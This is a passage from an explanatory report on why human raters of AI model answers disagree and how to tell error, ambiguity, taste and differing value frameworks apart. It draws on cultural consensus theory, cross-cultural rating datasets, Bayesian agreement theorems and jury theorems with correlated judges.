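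The objection is that writing such a rule puts a framework into the data. Three of the five raters ranked following the family's wish (F) above asking the father how much he wants to know (S). If all five then follow a guideline to prefer the answer that leaves the choice to the patient, S beats F by five votes to none, although nobody has changed their mind. A later user of the dataset would see perfect agreement and might mistake it for a shared moral view.

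Kraus and Kroll take a middle position, in which the meaning of a disagreement depends on the task. When anyone can observe the answer, such as how often a name occurs in a document, disagreement is error. When raters look for patterns that guidelines can define fairly well, such as what an image shows, some honest disagreement will remain. For tasks that draw on raters' own beliefs, such as spotting sexist language, Kraus and Kroll argue that no set of definitions can be exhaustive and still match how people use the concept. They still want clear instructions, training and a pilot study to find out whether disagreements come from the task's design.

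The two approaches serve different purposes, and a developer can use both with little extra work by asking each rater which answer the guideline favours and which answer they would choose themselves. All five raters would say the guideline favours S, but three would choose F themselves, so comparing the answers shows that the policy overrules three of the five. Prescriptive ratings are good evidence of whether people can apply a rule, but they can't show that people accept it.

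### Supplying facts and asking for reasons

Some raters may put F first only because they fear the news would shorten the father's life. To identify them, the developer can ask raters to assume that telling him would make no difference to how long he lives, even if they doubt it. Those who still choose F must have another reason.

A stipulation works less well when raters can't imagine the case as described, or go back to assuming the original fact without saying so. Differing standards of evidence are a more serious problem. A rater who trusts an eldest sister's sense of what her mother can bear may not accept a clinical study as decisive, so raters would still disagree about the facts. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Ghafouri and colleagues tested this check, so the number of disagreements it would remove is unknown.

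Written reasons help to sort the raters who are left. A rater who prefers S because it is warmly worded objects to F for a different reason than a rater who thinks the father is entitled to decide. Reading thousands of reasons by hand is slow, but *Labels have Human Values* (Parappan and Henao, 2026) describes a way to group judgments automatically. A language model turns the reasons into embeddings, which place similar texts close together, and a clustering program then divides them into a chosen number of groups. People or another language model can summarise each group. One group in the paper centred on care, duty and compassion, and another on protection, the law and avoiding harm.

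The groups consist of judgments, not people, so one rater may reason from duty in one case and from harm in the next. A judgment can also belong to several groups at once when the groups come from an expert list of values, such as the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, instead of from clustering. A language model assigned the values, and psychologists who checked a sample agreed with it 95 percent of the time.

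Parappan and Henao then train a model to be *multicalibrated*, meaning that its probabilities should be right within every group as well as overall. If 90 percent of one group accept an answer and 10 percent of another group of equal size do, a model that gives 50 percent for everybody is right on average but wrong about both groups. To prevent this, the training penalises any gap between the average prediction for a group and the answers its members gave. They report better predictions than existing methods on tasks that include toxic language and preferences between answers.

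Some of that gain may come from extra information the model gets in the test. When the groups come from clustered reasons, the model is given the group that a rater's reason for the new judgment falls into before it predicts that judgment, and a reason often reveals the judgment. The method also accepts reasons that a language model infers afterwards. These may be adequate for prediction, but they are of little use for diagnosis because they are the language model's guesses about why the rater chose as they did. Raters' own reasons also need checking against their behaviour, because a rater can give a respectable reason for a choice that came from taste.

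### Looking for one pattern across many cases

A rater's preference for short answers can persist through repeated questions, clarifications and stipulated facts, and the rater may sincerely describe it as respect for the reader. To distinguish this preference from a view about the family's role, the developer writes cases that vary the length of an answer independently of the side it takes. For example, each of eight cases about medical decisions could offer one answer that sides with the family and one that sides with the patient, with the family's answer shorter in four. A rater who prefers brevity will choose the family's answer only in those four, while a rater who thinks the family should decide will choose it in all eight. The probability of choosing it all eight times at random is 1 in 256.

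The same design can vary warmth, formatting and the order of the answers. It also shows when raters agree for unrelated reasons. A developer can spot such patterns by eye when there are only a few raters, but needs a statistical method when there are dozens of raters and questions.

### Cultural consensus theory

Anthropologists faced this problem long before language models. A researcher who asks people which illnesses are contagious gets contradictory answers and has no answer key for the culture's shared beliefs. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) showed how to estimate both the culture's answers and each person's knowledge of them from the pattern of agreement alone.

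Their model assumes that one set of answers applies to everyone, that people answer independently, and that each person $i$ has a fixed *competence* $D_i$, the chance of knowing the culture's answer to any question. Someone who doesn't know guesses among the $L$ options. Two people then give the same answer either because both know it or by luck:

$$P(\text{match}) = D_iD_j+\frac{1-D_iD_j}{L}$$

Solving for the product of the competences gives a measure of agreement corrected for guessing:

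$$D_iD_j=\frac{L\,P(\text{match})-1}{L-1}$$

For yes-or-no questions, corrected agreement is twice the match rate minus one. It is 0.6 for two people who match on 80 percent of questions, zero for two who match on half, and negative for two who mostly contradict each other.

The *agreement matrix* is a table with a row and a column for each person, and each cell holds the corrected agreement between two people. If everyone shares one culture, each cell is the product of those two people's competences, so a single list of competences reproduces the whole table. Two camps require more than one list. Any such table is a sum of simple patterns, each built from one list, and a pattern's *eigenvalue* measures its size. One eigenvalue much larger than the rest is a sign of one culture.

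Take two groups of three raters, with an agreement of 0.6 inside each group and 0.1 between them. The cells on the diagonal, where a person meets themselves, have no observed value, and here they also get 0.6. One pattern puts 0.35 in every cell. The other adds 0.25 to the cells within a group and subtracts 0.25 from those between groups, which restores 0.6 and 0.1. Six raters at 0.35 give an eigenvalue of 2.1, and six at 0.25 give 1.5. With within-group agreement $w$ and between-group agreement $b$, the two eigenvalues are

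$$3(w+b)\quad\text{and}\quad 3(w-b)$$

Romney and colleagues said the largest eigenvalue should be "several times" the next. Later researchers commonly require a ratio of at least 3 to 1. In this example, the ratio is above 3 when between-group agreement is above 0.3, which is half the within-group agreement.

| Raters | Agreement between groups | Two largest eigenvalues | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
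| 3 and 3 | 0.1 | 2.1 and 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 3 and 3 | 0.3 | 2.7 and 0.9 | 3 |
| 3 and 3 | 0.5 | 3.3 and 0.3 | 11 |
| 3 and 3 | −0.4 | 3.0 and 0.6 | 5 |
| 8 and 2 | 0.1 | 4.8 and 1.2 | 4.2 |

At 0.1, the 3-to-1 rule correctly finds no single culture, and at 0.5 it finds one. But the ratio alone is not enough. In the row with −0.4, the groups contradict each other on most questions, yet the ratio is 5 because the largest pattern is now the opposition between them. Romney and colleagues also require that nobody have a negative number in the largest pattern, which rules out this case because three of the six would have one.

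The last row passes both tests, even though eight raters hold one view, two hold another, and the groups agree no more than they did in the top row. The model can't distinguish the two dissenters' minority framework from poor knowledge of their culture. It estimates their competence at 0.17, against 0.77 for the others, and gives each of them about a sixth of a majority rater's weight when it infers the culture's answers.

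The choice of questions matters as much. Suppose each group has its own firm yes-or-no answers, and the two groups differ on a fifth of the questions. Between-group agreement is then 0.36, and the ratio for two groups of three is 4. With 32 routine cases and eight about families and patients, the analysis would find one culture even though the groups take opposite sides on all eight. Developers should therefore run the analysis on the contested topic by itself.

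Romney and colleagues illustrate this with data from Weller, who had asked 24 people in a Guatemalan town to classify 27 diseases as contagious or not, and 23 to say whether each needed a hot or a cold remedy. For contagion, the largest pattern accounted for 69 percent of the variance and the next for 8 percent, with an average competence of 0.82. For remedies, the figures were 23 and 20 percent, and 11 people had negative competence scores. A separate analysis of the other 12 people's answers found no consensus among them either. The townspeople shared a view of contagion but not of remedies, so a finding of "one culture" applies only to a group's answers on the topic tested.

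Where there is a single consensus, the method needs few people. By the paper's calculation, nine informants with an average competence of 0.7 are enough to classify 95 percent of true-or-false questions with 99 percent confidence. In a trial with 41 students and 40 general-knowledge questions, competences estimated without the answer sheet correlated at 0.93 with the students' real scores. The method identifies what a group believes, whether or not it is true. It got one question wrong, about the star of the film *Spartacus*, because most of the students did.

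The model's makers excluded idiosyncratic preferences, which they thought needed other models. A developer who uses it on ratings should therefore ask raters which answer would be right to give, not which one they like. To address weak points in the method, Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014) describe versions that can detect several subcultures with different answers, and Lacy and Snodgrass (2016), in *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)*, propose replacing the eigenvalue ratio with a different test of fit. *Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) applies consensus analysis to survey answers from both language models and people.

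### Telling a careless rater from a dissenting group

A developer who already suspects which raters form a group can avoid mistaking dissent for ignorance more directly. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) introduces a statistical model in which each group can have its own correct label for every item. Each rater gives their group's label with some probability and otherwise "spams", which here means departing from that label, deliberately or not. The model estimates every group's labels and every rater's reliability together from the ratings and group memberships.

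Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on artificial data with 150 raters, 80 percent in a majority group and 20 percent in a minority, and 500 items, each with two possible labels and five ratings. They varied the share of items on which the groups truly differed from none to all, and the average rate of spam from zero to 25 percent. Older methods that estimate a single correct label for each item recovered the minority's labels less accurately as the groups differed on more items. NUTMEG recovered most of them, and its estimates of raters' reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, against 0.58 for MACE, the older method it most resembles.

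The model did less well for the minority than for the majority. This is unsurprising, because with five raters drawn at random, about a third of items would have no minority rater and nearly three-quarters would have at most one. A single dissenting label could reflect the group's view or be a mistake. When an item has no minority rater, the model has to infer the group's label from other items.

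NUTMEG's estimates also showed some disagreement between groups when there was almost none, so a developer should not treat a low estimate as proof of a real division. The artificial raters fit the model's assumption that all members of a group share one view, but Ivey and colleagues acknowledge that views vary within real groups. NUTMEG treats someone who dissents within their group as a spammer, just as older methods treated minorities. The paper also reports that training on NUTMEG's labels improved predictions on real data. This encouraging result shows that the group labels carried useful information, but it doesn't establish that the groups had different frameworks.

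### Why demographic groups are poor substitutes

Nationality, ethnicity, age and gender are the easiest group memberships to record. Parappan and Henao allow grouping by such attributes but call the result a proxy for values, not a direct representation of them. The proxy can be weak, as in the Los Angeles survey, where ethnicity was the strongest predictor but barely improved guesses about whether a respondent wanted patients to hear a cancer diagnosis. Guessing that all 800 respondents did would have been wrong for about 28 percent of them, and guessing the majority view of each respondent's ethnic group would still have been wrong for about 27 percent.

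Knowing a person's ethnicity helped more in guessing their view on who should decide about life support, where it reduced wrong guesses from 49 to 36 percent. That improvement is useful for describing groups, but the guess is still wrong for more than a third of individuals. A model that inferred a user's framework from a Korean surname would often withhold the truth from someone who wanted to hear it.

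Ratings are a better basis for grouping raters than demographic records. Ivey and colleagues note that NUTMEG can use groups that a researcher has formed from raters' behaviour. This can be circular, because a program can split even random answers into two groups that appear to disagree. A developer can avoid this by forming the groups from half of the cases and checking whether they still differ on the other half. If they do, and their members' reasons differ in the same way, that is good evidence of two frameworks. The developer can then use demographic records to find out who holds each framework and whether the panel has left out some of the people who hold it.

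## What studies of raters from different cultures have found

Most evidence on how people from different cultures judge text and model answers comes from four projects. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had people talk to language models and score the answers. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked raters whether a chatbot's replies were safe. In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked how offensive social media comments were. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed people on which model answers they preferred, then built Meta's Community Alignment dataset.

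| Study | Raters | What they judged | Language | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 people born in 75 countries | answers from 21 models, in conversations the raters started | English | 1 |
| DICES, American set | 104 people in the US | 350 chatbot conversations | English | 104 |
| DICES, two-country set | 160 people in the US and India | 990 chatbot conversations | English | 60–70 |
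| D3CODE | 4,309 people in 21 countries | 4,554 comments | English | at least 24 |
| Community Alignment survey | 15,000 people in five countries | four answers to each of 60 prompts | five languages | about 5,000 |
| Community Alignment dataset | 3,603 people in the same countries | four answers to preset prompts and to their own | five languages | 10 or more on 2,582 prompts |

### Variation between countries and within them

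D3CODE allows the most direct comparison, because raters from eight world regions judged the same comments. Davani and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.14 among raters from the same region and from 0.09 to 0.11 among raters from different regions. After correction for multiple tests, agreement within a region reliably exceeded agreement across regions only in North America, Western Europe and Sub-Saharan Africa. Two raters from the same region were almost as likely to disagree as two from different regions. Agreement was low everywhere partly because the researchers drew half of the comments from those that had divided earlier raters.

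The Community Alignment survey found a similar pattern for model answers, with preferences varying widely within each country but little between countries. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, matched to the national population. For each prompt, participants chose among a standard answer from Meta's Llama model and three others that the researchers had selected to differ in values. Most sets of answers varied along one of two dimensions identified by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel: from traditional values (religion, family, authority) to secular-rational ones, or from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression. These dimensions explain much of the difference between countries in the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. Zhang, Milli and colleagues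 suggest that the countries looked more alike in their survey because its prompts were everyday requests, such as travel tips and writing help, rather than questions about God or abortion.

Some of the variation within countries is probably noise. Each participant saw 20 prompts, about seven on each of the two dimensions. The main analysis excludes choices of the standard answer, which Americans picked 61 percent of the time, so a typical American has about three choices per dimension, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. If everyone chose at random, averages of three such scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.24. A country of people with no leanings would therefore look fairly diverse. Only repeated questions or many more prompts per person could show how much of the observed spread is real.

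Country matters more when researchers ask about values in general. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) compares groups in the World Values Survey that differ in a single attribute. Its effect sizes imply that, excluding ties, changing country shifted the distribution of answers more than changing gender in about 92 percent of comparisons, and more than changing education level in about 82 percent. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) examines how closely language models match the values of individual Europeans. Differences between countries in how well the models matched barely changed after the researchers reweighted the samples to remove social and demographic differences, so country was not just a proxy for the traits they recorded.

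These results are compatible with large variation inside countries. If 30 percent of one country and 70 percent of another support a policy, the countries clearly differ, but nationality accounts for only 16 percent of the variance in opinion. In the Los Angeles survey of older people, ethnic group accounts for only about 14 percent of the variance in views on whether to tell a patient the diagnosis and about 9 percent on who should decide about life support, and the rest is between members of the same group.

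Grouping countries into clusters can hide this variation. In *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues asked website visitors whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash, and collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. For 130 countries, they calculated how strongly the average respondent preferred, for instance, to spare the young over the old. A clustering program then sorted these countries into Western, Eastern and Southern groups. The preference for sparing the young was weaker in the Eastern group. Topic choice cannot explain this result, because everyone faced the same kinds of dilemma. However, the visitors selected themselves, and the clusters were based on national averages, which don't show how much people within a country disagree.

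National figures can hide large differences between groups within a country. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which 49 percent of young Malaysians supported continued privileges for the Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous groups) and 48 percent preferred equal treatment. Among young Malays, 73 percent supported the privileges, while 65 percent of respondents in East Malaysia preferred equal treatment, so no single answer could represent "the Malaysian view". Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, similarly warn against treating country, language, values and practices as interchangeable measures of culture.

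### Other explanations for a difference between countries

When raters from different countries disagree, it may be because they talked about different things, read the text differently, joined the study for different reasons, or used the rating scale differently. Each study controls for only some of these possibilities.

The main problem with comparing regions in PRISM is that participants chose what to discuss. Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region, so a model that scores badly with Americans may have been asked harder questions. Kirk and colleagues reduced this problem by balancing the number of neutral, value-laden and controversial conversations. Model rankings still changed with region. Mistral-7b rose seven places among participants in Africa, and Llama-7b fell seven in Asia. These changes may still partly reflect topic, since people can choose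 different topics within the same type of conversation, or noise, since Kirk and colleagues found that rankings based on 100 people were very noisy.

Participants who happened to ask the same question provide a better comparison. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious people asked whether God exists. Ratings still differed when the question was the same, which is good evidence that topic choice doesn't fully explain the differences. It is less clear that participants disagreed about the same answers, because each saw replies from up to four of the 21 models.

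Language affects all the studies. D3CODE accepted only people who reported reading and writing English well, and let them mark comments they did not understand. Raters in North America, Oceania and Western Europe did so about 6 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent in Sub-Saharan Africa and the Sinosphere (China and culturally related countries). One would expect the opposite for English text. Raters in some regions may have been less willing to admit confusion, in which case some of their ratings reflect misreadings. The Community Alignment survey used professional translations, and half of the Indian participants chose Hindi. Translation lets more people take part, but may make an answer sound more formal or more blunt.

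*Recruitment* matters because paid online raters are not representative of their countries. In the Community Alignment dataset, 69 percent of the Indian raters were men, and the company that hired them required even those who rated answers in Hindi to know some English. Kirk and colleagues tested the effect of recruitment by letting randomly drawn groups of PRISM participants choose the best model for everyone. Groups drawn only from men tended to choose models that suited other people less well. Models chosen by 100 white Americans suited the average American slightly better than those chosen by a representative group of 100, but suited non-white Americans less well.

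*Scale use* is the hardest of these to separate from values. D3CODE's raters also completed a questionnaire on six moral values, including care, loyalty and purity, and a program sorted the raters into clusters. One cluster agreed most strongly with statements about all six values, and came mainly from the Indian cultural sphere, Sub-Saharan Africa and the Arab world. Another agreed least with most of them, and came mainly from Western Europe, Oceania and the Sinosphere. The two clusters may hold different values, or some raters may tick "agree" more readily. Comparing each person's answers with their own average would help separate these explanations, since it shows which values that person puts first.

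DICES has a similar difficulty with its yes-or-no questions. The American raters answered 16 safety questions about each conversation, and a single "yes" made their overall rating "unsafe". If one rater says yes to each question 2 percent of the time and another 4 percent, with each answer independent of the others, the first will call 28 percent of conversations unsafe and the second 48 percent. A small difference in how readily raters say yes can look like a major disagreement about safety.

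How much a group appears to agree also depends on the measure. Latine raters in DICES had the highest agreement with each other on a measure that corrects for chance, but white raters had the highest on two others, including the share of raters who chose the most popular response. This could happen if white raters gave one response so often that they would usually match by chance. The two-country set allows a comparison between India and the United States, but the paper focuses on the American set.

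### Answers that raters never see

All these comparisons depend on which answers raters could choose from. Developers usually produce candidate answers by running a model several times, with some randomness in its choice of words. Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested 21 models on their survey prompts and found that the answers in a set of four produced this way rarely differed much in values. On average, only 15 percent of the sets included an answer on the traditional side, and 30 percent included one on the survival side. In English, nearly all the models' answers were secular-rational and favoured self-expression.

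The researchers estimated that these answers matched only 41 percent of people's preference scores. This estimate is less reliable than the finding about the candidates because it relies on noisy individual survey scores. But even if only a modest minority had traditional preferences, those people would have found no candidate that fit their preferences in most of the sets.

In the daughter's case, a model might produce four versions of "ask your father first" in different words. A rater who thinks the daughter should follow her family's wish would have to choose between them by length or warmth, and the dataset would contain a disagreement about style. This may be one reason length came out as the most common cause of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, although nobody has tested this on those datasets.

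Zhang, Milli and colleagues proposed asking the model to give all four answers at once and to make them represent diverse values. They call this *negatively correlated sampling*, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets that included a traditional answer rose from 15 to 60 percent, and the share that included a survival answer rose from 30 to 53 percent.

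To test whether this improves training, the researchers used prompts from PRISM and had GPT-4o pick the most traditional answer in each set. They trained a small Llama model on these choices with direct preference optimization, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. GPT-4o then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. A score of 50 percent would mean training had made no difference.

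| Source of the candidate answers | How often the trained model's answer was more traditional |
|---|---|
| One model, sampled separately | 49% |
| PRISM's original 21 models | 56% |
| One model, asked for diverse values | 81% |

Using 21 models helped much less than asking one model for varied answers. The experiment used the same judge in training and testing, so it shows what a model can learn from such data, not what people want from the model. Because the answers in the Community Alignment dataset were generated by asking for diverse values, the disagreement in it is not a fair estimate of how often people would disagree about ordinary model answers.

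### How much comes from frameworks

How often raters disagree depends on the task. In the American part of DICES, the crowd's majority disagreed with safety experts on 34 percent of conversations. The experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" on 30 percent, and the reverse happened on 4 percent. The experts help write the company's rating guidelines, so they may have been applying stricter rules rather than spotting dangers the crowd had missed. In PRISM, the model that Americans chose most often won 45 percent of the time against three others, where chance would give 25 percent, so people preferred a different model's answer more than half the time.

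Before their conversations, PRISM's participants also rated how much various qualities matter in a language model. They largely agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness are important, giving them average ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100. They disagreed more about how important it is for a model to reflect their own values, which had an average rating of 54 and nearly twice the spread.

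Comments about social groups divided D3CODE's raters most. Davani and colleagues took the majority verdict on each comment in each of eight regions and calculated the standard deviation of those verdicts. It averaged 0.47 for comments that mentioned gender, sexual orientation or religion, 0.41 for a more general selection, and 0.31 for comments with moral language. These figures do not necessarily reflect regional differences, because a region might have only three raters for a comment. If half the people in every region found a comment offensive, the regional majorities would be like eight coin tosses, with an average standard deviation of about 0.46. People may therefore disagree about social-group comments as much within regions as between them.

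None of these studies gives a percentage for framework disagreement, and none ran the full series of checks for error, ambiguity, factual beliefs and taste. Aroyo and colleagues say more work is needed to separate sincere beliefs from rater error, poor task design and low-quality items. They removed 19 of the 123 American raters for careless work, partly because some had given every conversation the same label. This filter is sensible, but it could also remove someone who sincerely considered every conversation safe.

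Researchers could run some of the missing checks with two of the datasets. Davani and colleagues gave half of their raters a definition of extremely offensive language and let the others use their own. Comparing the two halves within each region would show how much disagreement a shared definition removes. The Community Alignment dataset shows which comparisons came from the same rater, with a median of 67 per person, and includes written reasons for 44 percent of comparisons. Researchers could use these to look for people who give similar reasons and make similar choices across many prompts.

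But they would find few shared cases like the daughter's. The instructions for generating the preset prompts ruled out politics, human rights, and physical and mental health. Raters could raise these subjects in their own prompts, but other raters would not normally judge the same answers. A test for framework disagreement would need a panel like this to judge the same medical and family cases, with some questions repeated and the relevant facts stated.

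## Whether more evidence or discussion brings raters to agree

If a developer assembles such a panel and the raters still disagree about whether the daughter should follow her family's wish, the developer could show them more evidence or let them discuss it. Two theorems guarantee that people will come to agree under certain conditions, but both concern beliefs about facts, and raters from different cultures may not meet the conditions.

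### When agreement is guaranteed

The game theorist Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that if two people have the same prior and reason correctly from their evidence, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. A prior is the set of probabilities a person holds before seeing any evidence. Common knowledge means that both people know the two current probabilities, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

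A card game shows how discussion can lead people to agree. Someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and Ana and Ben each estimate the probability that it is a 1 or a 4. Both know that Ana will learn only whether the number is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), and that Ben will learn only whether it is a 4. The card is a 1. Ana says one half. Ben, who knows the card is 1, 2 or 3, says one third. Ana says one half again. Ben can now infer that her number is low, because if it were high, she would have known from his answer that the card was a 3, and she would have said zero. He changes his answer to one half, and they agree, although neither has told the other what they learned about the card.

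The result depends on the raters sharing a prior. Two raters with different experiences of doctors and hospitals may start from different probabilities, in which case each can understand the other's opinion perfectly and still keep their own.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins removed that requirement in 1962. As QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture on their theorem, explains, Aumann's people share a prior but have private evidence, while Blackwell and Dubins's people have different priors but see the same evidence. Write $P$ and $Q$ for the two people's probabilities and $x_1,\ldots,x_n$ for the evidence so far. The distance between them is the largest gap in the probabilities they give to any future event $A$:

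$$d_n=\sup_A\left|P(A\mid x_1,\ldots,x_n)-Q(A\mid x_1,\ldots,x_n)\right|$$

If each person gives positive probability to everything the other thinks possible, both assign probability one to $d_n$ shrinking to zero as evidence accumulates.

The lecture simulates two people who watch a coin that lands heads 65 percent of the time. One starts out expecting heads 11 percent of the time and the other 89 percent. After 600 flips they give the next flip a 63.5 and a 64.7 percent chance of heads. But $d_n$ also covers events in the distant future, and it has fallen only from 0.99 to 0.23. By the lecture's approximation, it would take about 13,700 flips to reach 0.05. (Strictly, a related theorem covers this example, because both people gave zero probability to a rate of exactly 65 percent.)

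Merging can also fail completely. If one person is certain that the coin lands heads exactly 70 percent of the time and another is certain that it does so 30 percent of the time, $d_n$ stays at 1 no matter how many times they flip it.

### When raters read the same evidence differently

Blackwell and Dubins's theorem is about predicting further evidence, but raters usually care about something the evidence only indicates, such as whether patients like the father would rather not know their diagnosis. Call that hypothesis A, and the opposite, that they would rather know, hypothesis B. Suppose 60 of 100 such patients never ask what is wrong with them.

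One rater takes silence as a sign that a patient does not want to know. This rater expects 70 percent of patients to stay silent if A is true and 30 percent if B is true. The other rater thinks that patients who want to know are often too frightened to ask, while those who would rather not know ask in the hope of reassurance. This rater expects 30 percent silence under A and 70 percent under B. For the first rater, the evidence favours A over B by

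$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{60}\left(\frac{0.3}{0.7}\right)^{40}=\left(\frac{7}{3}\right)^{20}\approx 22.9\text{ million}$$

For the second rater, the evidence favours B by the same factor. If both raters started at even odds, then after seeing the same 100 patients they end at about 23 million to one in opposite directions.

Their beliefs about what patients want moved as far apart as possible, yet both now give a 70 percent probability that the next patient will be silent. They gave the same probability to every possible set of records from the start, so $d_n$ was zero throughout.

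These two raters are certain of what silence means. In *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) proved that raters who roughly agree on what a signal means, and are only slightly unsure of it, can also end up disagreeing. Each can be nearly certain of learning the truth eventually. But whatever they expect the signals to look like, some kinds of doubt, however small, will leave them far apart in the long run.

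In the main example, one rater is 99 percent sure that signals point to the true hypothesis between 69.5 and 70.5 percent of the time, and the other is 99 percent sure that the rate is between 71.5 and 72.5 percent. Each assigns the remaining 1 percent to the possibility that the signals are worthless and the rate could be anything. The first rater starts with a probability of two thirds for A, and the second with one third.

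If 70 percent of signals point to A in the long run, the first rater becomes almost certain of A. The second rater expected 72 percent (or 28 percent, if B were true), so they conclude that the signals are uninformative and still give A a probability of one third. If the rate is 72 percent, the second rater becomes almost certain of A and the first returns to their starting probability. At a rate that neither expected, such as 65 percent, both return to their starting probabilities. Their final probabilities differ by about a third or more in every case. Before seeing any signals, each rater is about 99 percent sure that they will learn the truth and equally sure that the other will not.

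People do reason this way. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a university president deciding whether to approve a promotion. The head of department tells her that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. She would be impressed if the candidate had a few papers in that journal, but if the candidate had 2,000, she would doubt what she had heard about it.

Whether a small doubt causes lasting disagreement depends on how fast a rater's probabilities fall with distance from the rate they expect. If they fall very fast, as in a normal distribution, the disagreement vanishes as the doubt shrinks, but if they fall slowly, some of it remains. For example, with a slow-falling Pareto distribution (exponent 2) and even starting odds, raters who expect rates of 80 and 60 percent stay about 20 percentage points apart, while raters who expect 75 and 65 percent stay about 6 points apart.

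Acemoglu and colleagues also show that when the doubt is small enough, beliefs stay close for a long time before they separate. With a few hundred signals, chance variation hides the difference between 70 and 72 percent, so the two raters in the example would move together. A panel judging model answers will see dozens of facts, not thousands, so raters who read the same fact in opposite ways are probably a bigger problem than raters who differ slightly about how reliable that fact is.

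The best remedy is evidence that the raters interpret the same way. For example, doctors could ask the 100 patients directly whether they want to know, and both raters might accept a plain answer. This won't work if one rater believes that patients say what their families want to hear.

### When raters agree on every fact

Suppose the raters agree on the facts. Following the family's wish (F) would leave the father fairly calm, at 8 on a ten-point scale, but with almost no say in his care, at 1. Asking him how much he wants to know (S) would leave him less calm, at 5, but with much more say, at 9. A rater who gives calm 80 percent of the weight prefers F, by 6.6 to 5.8. A rater who gives it 40 percent prefers S, by 7.4 to 3.8. Nothing more they could learn about the father would show that either set of weights is mistaken.

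New facts can still change the ranking. If a gentler way of asking left the father at 7 for calm, the first rater would score S at 7.4 and prefer it too. Evidence can therefore bring raters to the same answer while their priorities still differ, which is often all a developer needs. But it would not change the answer of a rater who thinks the decision belongs to the family, because a gentler question still hands the decision to the father. Collecting more ratings would not change that rater's answer either, since it only makes the reward model's scores steadier.

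### What a majority can show

A developer might reply that a large majority is evidence of the better answer. The best argument for this is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that one of two options is correct and that voters choose independently, each with the same better-than-even chance of being right. Then the chance that the majority is right increases with the number of voters and approaches certainty. If each voter is right 60 percent of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75 percent of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98 percent. If each voter's chance is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. At 40 percent, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 2 percent of the time.

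The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls reliance on a correct answer the central philosophical commitment of such theorems. There is a correct answer to whether bad news shortens patients' lives, but there is one to whether F is better than S only if there is a moral truth for the raters to find. A majority vote is evidence of that truth only if raters do better than chance at finding it, and nobody has an answer key to test whether they do. Even if each of the five raters had a 60 percent chance of being right, their three-to-two vote would make F only 60 percent likely to be the better answer.

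Independence is also hard to secure. A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other, but it does not make their errors independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, shared language and concepts, and even heat or noise in the room as common causes that can lead many people to make the same mistake. Raters who work from one set of guidelines share several of these causes.

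In theory, one can restore independence by looking at each kind of case separately, which holds fixed everything the voters have in common. But some kinds of case will mislead most people, and on those the voters are no longer better than chance. Dietrich (2008) concluded that no single interpretation of the probabilities justifies both of Condorcet's premises at once. For example, raters might be right 70 percent of the time on four questions out of five and 30 percent of the time on the fifth, where a confidently stated falsehood misleads most of them. Each rater would be right 62 percent of the time overall. A huge panel would get nearly all the ordinary questions right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so its accuracy would level off at 80 percent.

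A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much correlation costs. If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of $\rho$, the average of $n$ raters is as precise as the average of this many independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

However many raters the developer adds, this number can't exceed $1/\rho$.

| Raters | Worth, at a correlation of 0.01 | Worth, at a correlation of 0.1 |
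|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 10.0 |

If the correlation between raters is 0.1, a thousand raters provide about as much information as ten independent ones, and the last 900 together add less than one independent rater would.

Two recent papers measured such correlations among language models acting as judges, rather than among people. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The majority was right on 72 percent of items, while a simulation of independent judges with the same individual error rates predicted about 94 percent. However, Kohli took the majority view of 100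 human annotators as the correct answer, so some of the answers counted as errors may be minority readings that many people share.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten judges on pairs of model answers. The average correlation between judges was 0.21, which made the ten equivalent to 3.5 independent judges, their "effective number". This number depended more on the variety of judges than on how many there were. On one benchmark, six of the most capable models had an effective number of 1.9, and adding five weaker models of other kinds raised it to 3.8. But the majority vote of three of the capable models was slightly more accurate than that of all eleven models, at 93.3 percent against 91.5. Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number does not predict how accurate a majority will be. When a subset of the judges shares a blind spot, the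 average correlation can even fall while the majority becomes less reliable.

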